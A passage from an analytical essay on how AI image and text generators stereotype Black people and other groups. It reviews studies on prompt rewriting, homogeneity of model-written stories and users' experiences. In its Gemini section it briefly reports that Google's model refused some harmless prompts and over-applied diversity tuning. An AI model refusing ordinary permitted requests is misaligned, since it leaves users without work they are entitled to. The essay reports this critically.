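Switzerland and the Nordic countries scored highest. Between 77 and 96 percent of the prompts for these places received one of the ten words, such as "snow", "alpine" or "chalet", while only 15 to 22 percent of the added vocabulary was distinctive. Urman and colleagues say that only both shares together indicate flattening, but an average can be high when only one of them is.

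The researchers found that the most distinctive words for each place included pyramids and sphinxes for Egypt, sombreros and mariachi bands for Mexico, and deserts and palms for Saudi Arabia.

The audit supports the colonial-discourse argument only in part. A picture of modern Egypt with pharaonic scenery fits Said's account of an Orient that never develops. But the system stereotyped Switzerland, which had no colonial ruler, more than it did Egypt. This looks like a general reliance on tourist images, which would count against the colonial label. The content of the stereotypes may still differ in a way that matters, since images of chalets and chocolate don't imply that the Swiss are unfit to govern themselves.

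Cameroon is the only place in sub-Saharan Africa in the audit. Its distinctive words included "tropical", "vegetation" and "palm" in all three systems, "mud" in Imagen and "loincloth" in GPT-Image. "Loincloth" recalls Midjourney's captions for human zoos, but it may be a translation error. The Cameroonian prompts were in French, and GPT-Image often answered in the language of the prompt, so the researchers machine-translated its text into English. The French word "pagne" can mean a loincloth, but in Cameroon it usually means the printed cotton cloth people wear every day. The same list includes "wax", a common name for that cloth.

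### Comparing pictures with and without rewriting

Stereotyped text doesn't prove that the rewriting causes stereotyped pictures, because the image model might have drawn the koala anyway. Urman and colleagues tested whether it does with two image models that have no rewriting stage, SDXL Lightning and Flux 2. They gave each model the original prompts and GPT-Image's rewritten versions, and kept all other settings the same. A third model described the pictures, and they compared the descriptions.

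When prompts were rewritten, the flattening score rose from 0.75 to 0.86 for SDXL and from 0.85 to 0.98 for Flux. Kangaroos and the outback became distinctive of Australia, and pubs and cobblestones of Britain, only with the rewritten prompts. Between 13 and 15 words per model became significantly more common, and only one or two became less common. Since the request and the image model were the same in each comparison, the rewriting must have caused the difference.

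India was a partial exception because the stereotypes came from both the image models and the prompt rewriting. Both models drew bindis and curry from the original prompts, and the rewriting added marigolds and the Taj Mahal.

This experiment covered only the United States, Britain, Australia and India, and only GPT-Image's rewriting. The researchers added a smaller test with Switzerland to separate the effects of rewriting and language. Rewriting an English prompt again changed the pictures a good deal and introduced fondue and lederhosen. Neither experiment included an African country, so the argument that rewriting causes stereotyped pictures of Cameroon relies on analogy with the countries tested.

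The experiments also don't show how much of the stereotyping in the commercial systems comes from rewriting. On average, 33 to 46 percent of the words that most distinguished a place in descriptions of those systems' pictures also distinguished it in the rewritten prompts. The image models may have supplied much of the rest. Even the shared words may not reflect the effect of rewriting, because an image model might have drawn the same things from the original prompt.

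### Gemini in February 2024

Companies can also use these later stages to make pictures more diverse. Google's attempt to do so became a public controversy in February 2024, three weeks after its Gemini chatbot began generating pictures of people. Users shared images of Black Vikings and female popes, and racially diverse pictures that Gemini produced for prompts such as "founding fathers". Google then stopped the chatbot from generating pictures of people.

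In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Google senior vice president Prabhakar Raghavan (2024) explained that the company had tuned the feature to show a range of people, since someone who asks for football players probably doesn't want them all to have the same ethnicity. The tuning failed to account for requests "that should clearly not show a range". Separately, the model had become much more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless prompts. Raghavan added that a request for "a Black teacher in a classroom" or "a white veterinarian with a dog" should produce exactly that.

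The explanation doesn't say whether the tuning changed the image model itself, rewrote users' prompts, or both. DALL-E 3's family picnic example shows how rewriting can produce this effect by assigning an ethnicity to everyone before the image model starts.

The Google Gemini controversy can be read as a failed correction. Image generators had a record of showing mostly white people unless someone asked for others, and Google's remedy was too crude. It can also be read as a new bias, and some critics accused Google of trying to rewrite history. Nieto McAvoy and Kidd (2025), in *AI failure in the Google Gemini Controversy*, analysed international reporting on the episode and found praise as well as outrage. They suggest a more favourable interpretation, in which the images were a kind of "epistemic disobedience", a term from decolonial theory for refusing to accept Western rules about what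 counts as knowledge. They conclude that our picture of the past "has always been synthetic".

The first two readings are compatible. Google's account of its motive is plausible, but a rule that reliably changes the race of historical figures is a structural bias whatever its purpose. Calling the result "disobedience" is generous. A picture of Black men among the American founders may unsettle viewers' expectations, but it also hides that many founders enslaved Black people. Critics of colonial discourse have as much reason as anyone to object to that omission.

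A general instruction to add diversity works best when a request doesn't specify race and no facts determine it, such as a request for an image of someone walking a dog. In these cases, the instruction can reduce erasure, but it does less about confinement. It changes who appears without changing how they are depicted, so a generator could follow it perfectly and still show every Black woman wearing a crown.

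More specific instructions seem to work better. Dai and colleagues had a language model rewrite prompts to make the resulting pictures less stereotyped while keeping the scene the same. When they told the model which stereotype the prompt tended to evoke, a combined score for both aims rose by 8.6 points from a baseline of 27.4. When they didn't, it fell by 0.8 points, which could easily be chance. A company that wants to correct a stereotype by rewriting prompts therefore has to identify the stereotype first.

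### Whether the data explain the later stages too

Defenders of the data explanation can reasonably reply that the models that rewrite prompts and score answers learned from much the same text as the models they are used with. A rewriting model adds koalas to prompts about Australia because people who write about Australia mention koalas. Urman and colleagues themselves suggest that similar stereotypes in three systems point to shared data and training methods.

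Reward models can inherit preferences from pretraining. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) built reward models from two existing language models, Llama and Gemma, using the same human comparisons and settings. The Llama version gave relatively high scores to words about achievement and independence, and the Gemma version to words about relationships. The two language models already differed in this way after pretraining alone. The difference narrowed as the researchers used more human comparisons, and about 100,000 removed most of it, but reward models built from a third family, Qwen, still differed at that point.

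That study concerned values, not race, and the evidence on dialect is less direct. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) found that six language models gave standard English continuations a higher probability even after text in African American English. One would expect this if the preference came before the scoring stage, but at least one of the six, DeepSeek-R1, had already been through post-training.

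Researchers could adapt Christian and colleagues' design to stories. They could take the two language models proposed earlier, one trained with colonial writing and outsiders' descriptions and one without, and turn both into reward models using the same human comparisons. Both would then score matched stories about resilient and ambitious Black heroines. If only the first model scored the resilient heroines higher, its additional training text would be influencing the scores. If both models scored them higher by the same margin, the human comparisons would be the more likely source, and repeating the test with different raters could confirm it.

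The same pair of models could rewrite image prompts under identical instructions, with one image model drawing all the results. The researchers should also compare instructions that ask for vivid local detail with instructions that ask only for clearer wording, because a rewriting model can have learned about koalas without mentioning them. If the koalas appeared only when the instructions asked for local detail, the stereotype would have come from the training text, but the company's instructions would have caused it to appear in the picture.

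## Does a narrow range of outputs limit imagination?

The last step of the colonial-discourse argument is the claim that a narrow set of stories limits what anyone can imagine about Black lives.

A critic who writes that a model "limits imagination" can mean at least three things. The model may rarely write about characters such as a Black accountant with no interest in her ancestors. It may be unable to write about such a woman even when a user asks. Or its users may stop imagining her themselves.

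Each claim needs its own evidence. A chatbot could write about the accountant in only one story out of a thousand and still write about her well on request. Even a chatbot that could never write about her might have no effect on someone who reads many novels by Black authors.

*The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (2026) defines a text as rare if that text and all similar ones have a low probability given a particular prompt. A text about an accountant can therefore be rare after "a Black woman" and common after "a Black accountant". One cause of rarity is mode collapse, in which a model concentrates on the most common patterns in its training data and distorts or drops the others.

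### Whether stories about Black people are more alike

Homogeneity is how alike the outputs about one group are to each other, whatever their content. Researchers usually measure it by turning each text into an embedding and averaging the cosine over every pair of texts:

$$\text{homogeneity} = \frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}\cos(e_i, e_j)$$

Here $n$ is the number of texts, and $e_i$ and $e_j$ are the embeddings of two of them. A higher average means the texts are more alike.

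*Large Language Models Portray Socially Subordinate Groups as More Homogeneous* (Lee, Montgomery and Lai, 2024) applied this measure to ChatGPT. Psychologists had found that people tend to see less powerful groups as more uniform, and the researchers tested whether the model's texts had the same slant. In July 2023 they asked GPT-3.5 for 30-word texts about men and women from four American ethnic groups. The requests covered 13 formats, including biographies, funny stories and horror stories. They collected 500 texts per request, for a total of 52,000.

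The texts about African Americans were 0.33 standard deviations more alike than those about white Americans. If the similarity scores roughly follow a bell curve, a random pair of texts about African Americans would be more alike than a random pair about white Americans about 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if the groups did not differ. The two most similar stories about African American men both begin "In a world divided by prejudice" and end with people embracing unity.

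The difference persisted when the researchers computed the embeddings in six other ways. Shared subject matter explained part of it, since texts about minorities dealt with hardship more often. But texts about minorities were still more alike when the researchers compared only texts about hardship, or only texts about other subjects.

The study's very large test statistics overstate the certainty of the result. Each text belongs to 499 pairs, so the pairs are not independent, and all the texts come from the same 13 formats. This affects the estimate's precision but not its size.

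Two of the researchers then questioned their own measure. The program that computes embeddings is itself a language model that learned from ordinary text. It might place texts about a minority close together because of the group's name, even when the texts have little else in common. Lee and Lai (2024), in *Probability of Differentiation Reveals Brittleness of Homogeneity Bias in GPT-4*, therefore did without embeddings. They had GPT-4 complete sentences about people with 120 different first names, using one word or expression for what each person was eating, playing, reading and so on. There were 18 activities and 50 answers per name for each. Then they calculated the chance that two randomly chosen answers would differ:

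$$P_d = 1 - \sum_i p_i^2$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of answers that gave option $i$. If 70 percent of the answers are basketball and 30 percent are tennis, $P_d$ is $1 - (0.49 + 0.09) = 0.42$. With five equally common sports, $P_d$ is 0.80.

The earlier result did not replicate. Averaged over the 18 activities, $P_d$ was 0.54 for Black names and 0.51 for white names, and the difference could easily be due to chance. GPT-4's Black characters commuted to work in more varied ways than its white ones (0.40 against 0.13) but read a slightly narrower range of books (0.70 against 0.77). Lee and Lai also tried GPT-3.5, the model used in the first study, and tried group labels in place of names. Neither test showed a consistent difference between Black and white people.

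Lee and Lai conclude that the bias is "brittle". When they changed "person" to "individual" in the prompts, only 7 of 72 comparisons between groups matched the original results, although they had expected about 83 percent to match. That gap is probably exaggerated, because the test's margins of error look far too small. For sports, the plausible values of $P_d$ run from 0.57 to 0.75 for Black names and from 0.64 to 0.79 for white names. These ranges overlap a good deal, yet the range for the standardised difference between the groups is only 1.22 to 1.41. Margins that narrow would make sense for 1,000 independent measurements, but the researchers had 1,000 computer resamples of the same answers. With wider margins, more comparisons would have matched.

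The failure to replicate removes the support for a general claim that models portray Black people as more uniform in everything they do. It is weaker evidence about stories, because a one-word answer has no plot and two heroines who both play tennis can lead very different lives. Lee and Lai suspect that the bias may appear mainly in longer texts or when the model can choose the subject.

*Vision-Language Models Generate More Homogeneous Stories for Phenotypically Black Individuals* (2024) did use stories. It showed models computer-generated faces of Black Americans and asked for stories about them. The stories were more alike for faces with features that people more strongly associate with being Black. The study also measured similarity between texts, so the doubt about embeddings applies, though less strongly, since all the faces represented the same group.

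Other groups may fare worse. Lutz and colleagues collected personas from five open models, and those of Middle Eastern and Hispanic people varied the least.

### One plot for 236 countries

A narrow range of outputs may also affect everyone. In January 2025 Rettberg and Wigers asked GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, to "Write a 1500 word potential American story". They varied the nationality in the prompt to cover 236 countries and collected 50 stories for each, or 11,800 in all.

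Most of the stories in the study have the same plot. Someone living in a small town, or returning to it from the city, learns that the community is losing its traditions. She organises an event, often a festival, and the town recovers. In a story for Ghana, the young people of a village have forgotten its traditions for their smartphones, and the heroine teaches everyone the old dances. Of the 50 American stories, 23 have titles that begin with "The Last Train", and 20 of the Norwegian ones are called "The Whispering Pines". The stories contain hardly any romance, and wars stay in the background.

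This is an odd plot for Norway. Askeladden, the best-known hero of Norwegian folktales, leaves his family, tricks his opponents and wins a princess and half a kingdom, rather than returning home to organise a festival.

The stories also weaken the idea that heritage is a theme reserved for Black characters. Norwegian heroines often set out because of a grandmother's tale or an old family map, and American heroines teach their neighbours to be proud of the town's past. Resilience isn't reserved for Black characters either. Palestinian characters "stand firm", "stand tall" and "stand together", while in the Norwegian stories "stand" mostly describes where a character is. Markedness may be part of the reason, since a request for a "Norwegian story" names an identity just as one for "a Black woman" does.

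The American plot, in which a woman leaves a stressful city job and takes up art or community work in a small town, is close to the plot that Bonil and colleagues found in stories about white women. Perhaps a white heroine gets the model's standard American story and a Black heroine gets a special one. But this is only a guess, because the two studies used different models and requests.

Rettberg and Wigers's evidence comes from one model and essentially one prompt. They closely read only the stories for four nationalities, sampled the others, and had no matching collection of human stories. In *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, Thennal and Hatzel (2026) compared human stories with those of ten models, taking the prompts and human stories from a Reddit forum where people write fiction for each other. They used human readers and three automatic methods to assess how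 similar the narratives were.

The models' stories were consistently more alike than the human ones. The most capable models converged on a generic narrative. Each of their stories resembles a human story well enough that a reader who sees only one may notice nothing wrong, but as a group they lack the variety of stories by many human authors.

*Large language models that replace human participants* (2024) reports a similar loss when models answer questions as members of demographic groups. The models' answers were less varied than people's for every group and every type of question.

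To show that Black characters lose more than others, a study would need four collections: human and model stories about Black heroines, and human and model stories about white heroines, all written for the same prompts and at similar lengths. The extra loss would be

$$L = (H_B - M_B) - (H_W - M_W)$$

where $H$ is the variety of the human stories, $M$ is the variety of the model's stories, and the subscripts stand for Black and white heroines. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that variety runs from 0 to 1, that human stories score 0.80 for both groups, and that the model's stories score 0.50 for Black heroines and 0.60 for white ones. The losses are 0.30 and 0.20, so Black heroines lose an extra 0.10.

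Now suppose that the human stories about Black heroines had scored only 0.70. Both losses would be 0.20, and the model would have narrowed both sets of stories equally. The gap between its Black and white heroines would already have existed in human writing. Lee and colleagues' study can't distinguish these cases because it included no human texts.

### Asking for what is missing

A text generator can usually write about an unusual character if the user describes her. But Thennal and Hatzel found that telling a model what to avoid (negative prompting) did not meaningfully reduce the sameness of its stories, and neither did changing the temperature.

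The best-known evidence that a system *cannot* produce something comes from pictures. In the 2023 commentary on global health images, Alenichev and two colleagues tried to reverse the usual roles by asking Midjourney for Black African doctors caring for suffering white children. Midjourney could draw each separately, but when the researchers asked for both together, it made the children Black almost every time, across hundreds of pictures.

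Midjourney may have learned a link between suffering children and Black children that was too strong for the request to override. But image generators of that period also had trouble keeping two descriptions apart, and would give the hat meant for one person to the other. Requesting a doctor in a green coat and a child in a red one would have been a useful control. If Midjourney had mixed up the coats as often as it changed the children's race, the weakness would be general. The two causes can also combine, since a generator that mixes up descriptions will tend to produce the picture it has learned best.

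Repeated failure can't strictly prove that a generator is unable to produce a given image. If it fails in all 300 attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as about 1 percent (the upper 95 percent limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of attempts). But a 1 percent success rate is hardly more useful than zero to a charity that needs a picture for a leaflet.

No one seems to have published a repeat of this test with 2026 image generators. They follow detailed descriptions much better than Midjourney did in 2023, so they would probably pass. The old result is therefore poor evidence about what current systems can draw.

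Even when a system can produce a picture, some users have to work harder to get it. *What If AI Carried Her Imagination?* (Li, Brown and colleagues, 2026) describes a storytelling programme at a community centre in Pittsburgh, where ten Black girls aged 10 to 12 used ChatGPT over seven weekends in early 2025. Nearly all the girls who created human characters got pictures of white or light-skinned people by default. One girl asked for "darker skin" more than six times without success before trying "make her look like an African American" and "Blacker".

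Another girl wanted a rebellious 14-year-old rock star with "light skin", a phrase that Black Americans commonly use for Black people with lighter complexions. ChatGPT drew a white girl. Asking for "a light chocolate skin" produced a picture closer to what she wanted, but the rock star turned white again when she asked to see the whole body. She finally got a picture she liked by asking for "an African girl".

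The tool could draw her heroine, but only after she replaced her own words with one that names another continent. A girl who wanted a white rock star would presumably have got her picture on the first attempt. OpenAI has since released newer image generators, and the number of attempts a user needs would be a good measure of whether they have improved.

### What happens to people who use these systems

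The claim that people come to imagine less needs to be tested in experiments on people. Rettberg and Wigers cite a 2025 experiment by Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha in which 118 people in India and the United States wrote with and without AI suggestions. The suggestions made participants' writing more alike and moved the Indian participants' writing closer to Western norms.

This is good evidence that suggestions change what people write, but weaker evidence that they limit imagination, because a writer may accept a bland phrase to save time while having a better one in mind. To show a lasting effect, the researchers would have had to remove the suggestions and find that the Indian participants still wrote in a more Western way. Black writers might respond differently from the Indian writers in the experiment.

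Rettberg and Wigers had a small experience of the same kind when the journal to which they had submitted their article ran it through an AI editing tool. When they checked the changes, they found that the tool had Americanised the spelling, altered direct quotations and changed the name of the Mexican researcher Rafael Pérez y Pérez to "Rafael Pérez and Pérez".

*Should AI Mimic People?* (Basoah, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) also reports problems with names. The researchers interviewed 13 Black Americans about writing tools such as autocorrect, Grammarly and ChatGPT, and watched them use Google Docs and ChatGPT. The participants valued the tools for improving their style and making them look more professional. But the tools failed to recognise names and expressions common in Black communities, and participants found the corrections hurtful. Many felt that the technology "wasn't built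 for us", and some feared that it would marginalise their culture further.

They were also uncomfortable when a tool tried to write in African American English, because the choice seemed to be based on assumptions about them. A company can't satisfy these users just by adding more dialect to its training data. Leaving the dialect out treats their ordinary speech as a mistake, but when a tool uses it unprompted, they wonder why it was assumed that they talk that way.

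Interviews with 13 people can show that such experiences exist and what they are like, but not how common they are. All the participants already used these tools, so the study leaves out anyone the tools had put off altogether, and 12 of the 13 were under 35. The feared harm to Black culture is a prediction that interviews can't test.

The girls in Pittsburgh used AI to write stories that challenged stereotypes. Their programme drew on Afrofuturism, a cultural movement that imagines Black futures through technology and science fiction. The organisers asked, for example, what would happen if Black women and girls led the field of technology. The girls' heroes were mostly Black girls, including "an African rich girl wearing Jordan shoes" and an alien with braids. Their stories included robots, school gyms and Stanley water bottles. Li and colleagues suggest that AI may help children of this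 age because their ideas often exceed their ability to draw or write.

These stories show that using a biased system need not shrink a person's imagination. The girls knew what they wanted, saw that the pictures were wrong and kept going. But the adults beside them had designed the programme to encourage this, and a child alone with the same tool might have accepted the white rock star. The same adults also studied the results, with no comparison group and no test of what the girls wrote before or afterwards.

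Far more people read stories than write them, and the effect on readers is even less clear. Lee and colleagues review psychological experiments in which people who came to see a group as more varied stereotyped its members less and showed less prejudice. It is reasonable to expect uniform stories to have some effect in the opposite direction. But those experiments changed people's views deliberately and did not use AI-generated fiction, so they give little idea of how large the effect would be.

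An experiment could test whether a narrow range of outputs limits imagination. Researchers would randomly assign people to read ten default chatbot stories about Black women, ten varied stories about Black women by human authors, or ten stories about something else. A week later, everyone would write a story about a Black woman without AI. Coders who didn't know which stories each person had read would then compare the variety of the stories in each group. Without the third group, researchers couldn't tell whether a difference between the other two arose because the chatbot stories had narrowed people's ideas or because the human stories had widened them.

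### Whether Black authors chose these themes

A sceptic can accept that models overuse themes of ancestry and resistance but still reject the word "colonial", because Black authors have chosen these themes too. Li and colleagues point out that Black people have long used stories to express themselves, pass on knowledge and imagine freedom. They describe the film *Black Panther*, which is set in an African country that was never colonised, as rebuilding Black stories around ties to African ancestors. If a model learned to write wise grandmothers from such work, it is repeating how Black people describe themselves, and a critic who calls the result colonial risks dismissing Black authors' own work as colonial too.

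The models may not have learned the theme mainly from Black novelists. Rettberg and Wigers cite evidence that GPT-4 and ChatGPT learned more about popular novels by white Americans than about novels by Black Americans or English-language novels from other parts of the world. Black authors' poems, essays and speeches could still have contributed, as could publishers' descriptions of their books.

People also don't always choose freely how they describe themselves. Literary scholars use the term "extroverted African novel" for novels that African authors write more for international readers than for other Africans. An author may value a theme and also know that it sells abroad, and counting themes can't separate the two motives.

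*Large language models that replace human participants* compares models' answers with those of a group's members and those of outsiders imitating the group. Researchers could test stories the same way. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the heroine draws strength from her ancestors in 40 percent of Black women's own stories, 70 percent of other people's stories about Black women, and 90 percent of a model's. Self-description would then explain less than half of the model's rate, and the model would be closer to the outsiders. If the figure for Black women's own stories were 85 percent, the sceptic would be largely right.

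That study found that models portrayed Black men and women more realistically when the prompt used a name associated with the group than when it stated the group. Some of the difference between a model's stories and people's descriptions of themselves may therefore come from the words "a Black woman" in the prompt.

None of the Pittsburgh girls' character descriptions that Li and colleagues quote mentions ancestors or hardship. One girl has freckles, another is rich, and the rock star wants to "make the world normal again". Ten children's self-descriptions can't represent Black literature, and the programme had pointed the girls towards the future, but their characters at least suggest how much there is to choose from other than ancestors and hardship.

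Bonil and colleagues object to these themes only when they become the only roles available, so their reply doesn't depend on where the themes came from. An author who writes about her grandmother's strength can write her next book about a jewel thief, and a reader can choose a different author. If a model always wrote the most likely story, its readers wouldn't have that choice.

This is a good reply, and it makes the objection less damaging than it first seems. But models do write about other Black women, such as Amina the tailor, and nobody has counted how many appear in a large sample from a current chatbot. The evidence better supports the claim that models give Black women a few roles too often by default than the claim that these are the only roles they give them. Someone who asks for the jewel thief will very probably get her, so the narrow range mainly affects people who don't think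 to ask.

### Whom researchers ask

To judge whether a story resembles how Black people describe themselves, researchers have to ask Black people to describe themselves or to assess the story. Computer scientists seldom do this. Smith, Thompson and colleagues (2026) reviewed 91 research papers on generative AI and Black communities, along with 28 news articles, opinion pieces and reports, in *Shaping the Future of Generative AI for Black Communities*. Only 14 of the papers involved Black communities directly, and only 3 treated Black participants as sources of knowledge and not just as subjects.

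Smith and colleagues argue that the research itself confines Blackness. Many papers reduce it to skin tone or dialect, which a program can measure, and then treat any difference from a supposed mainstream as a fault to correct. Of the 91 papers, 78 recommended technical improvements. In one study of chatbots that give financial advice, the test questions exaggerated African American English so much that they reproduced the kind of stereotype the researchers were looking for.

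The papers also explained harm differently from the articles and reports. Of the 28 articles and reports, 25 blamed current institutions and policies, and 21 blamed historical injustice. The most common explanation in the papers was biased training data, which 55 of them gave, while 30 gave no explanation. Smith and colleagues object that stopping at the data leaves out the social conditions that produced it, a history that critics of colonial discourse try to supply.

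The criticism applies to much of the evidence on homogeneity. The cosine similarity between two 30-word texts can't show whether a Black reader would find either of them dull, moving or false. But Black readers and writers could decide which differences between stories matter, and researchers could then count those differences.

The review has weaknesses of its own. It covers only computing research and leaves out the humanities and most social science, where studies of Black writers and audiences are more likely to appear. Only one researcher coded each paper. The article states that no paper recommended regulation, but its table lists five that did. Smith and colleagues sorted the problems in each paper into five kinds of harm, so their method was better suited to finding harm than to finding what Black users had made with the technology. They would presumably have welcomed the Pittsburgh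 programme, but it appeared after their search ended in December 2025.
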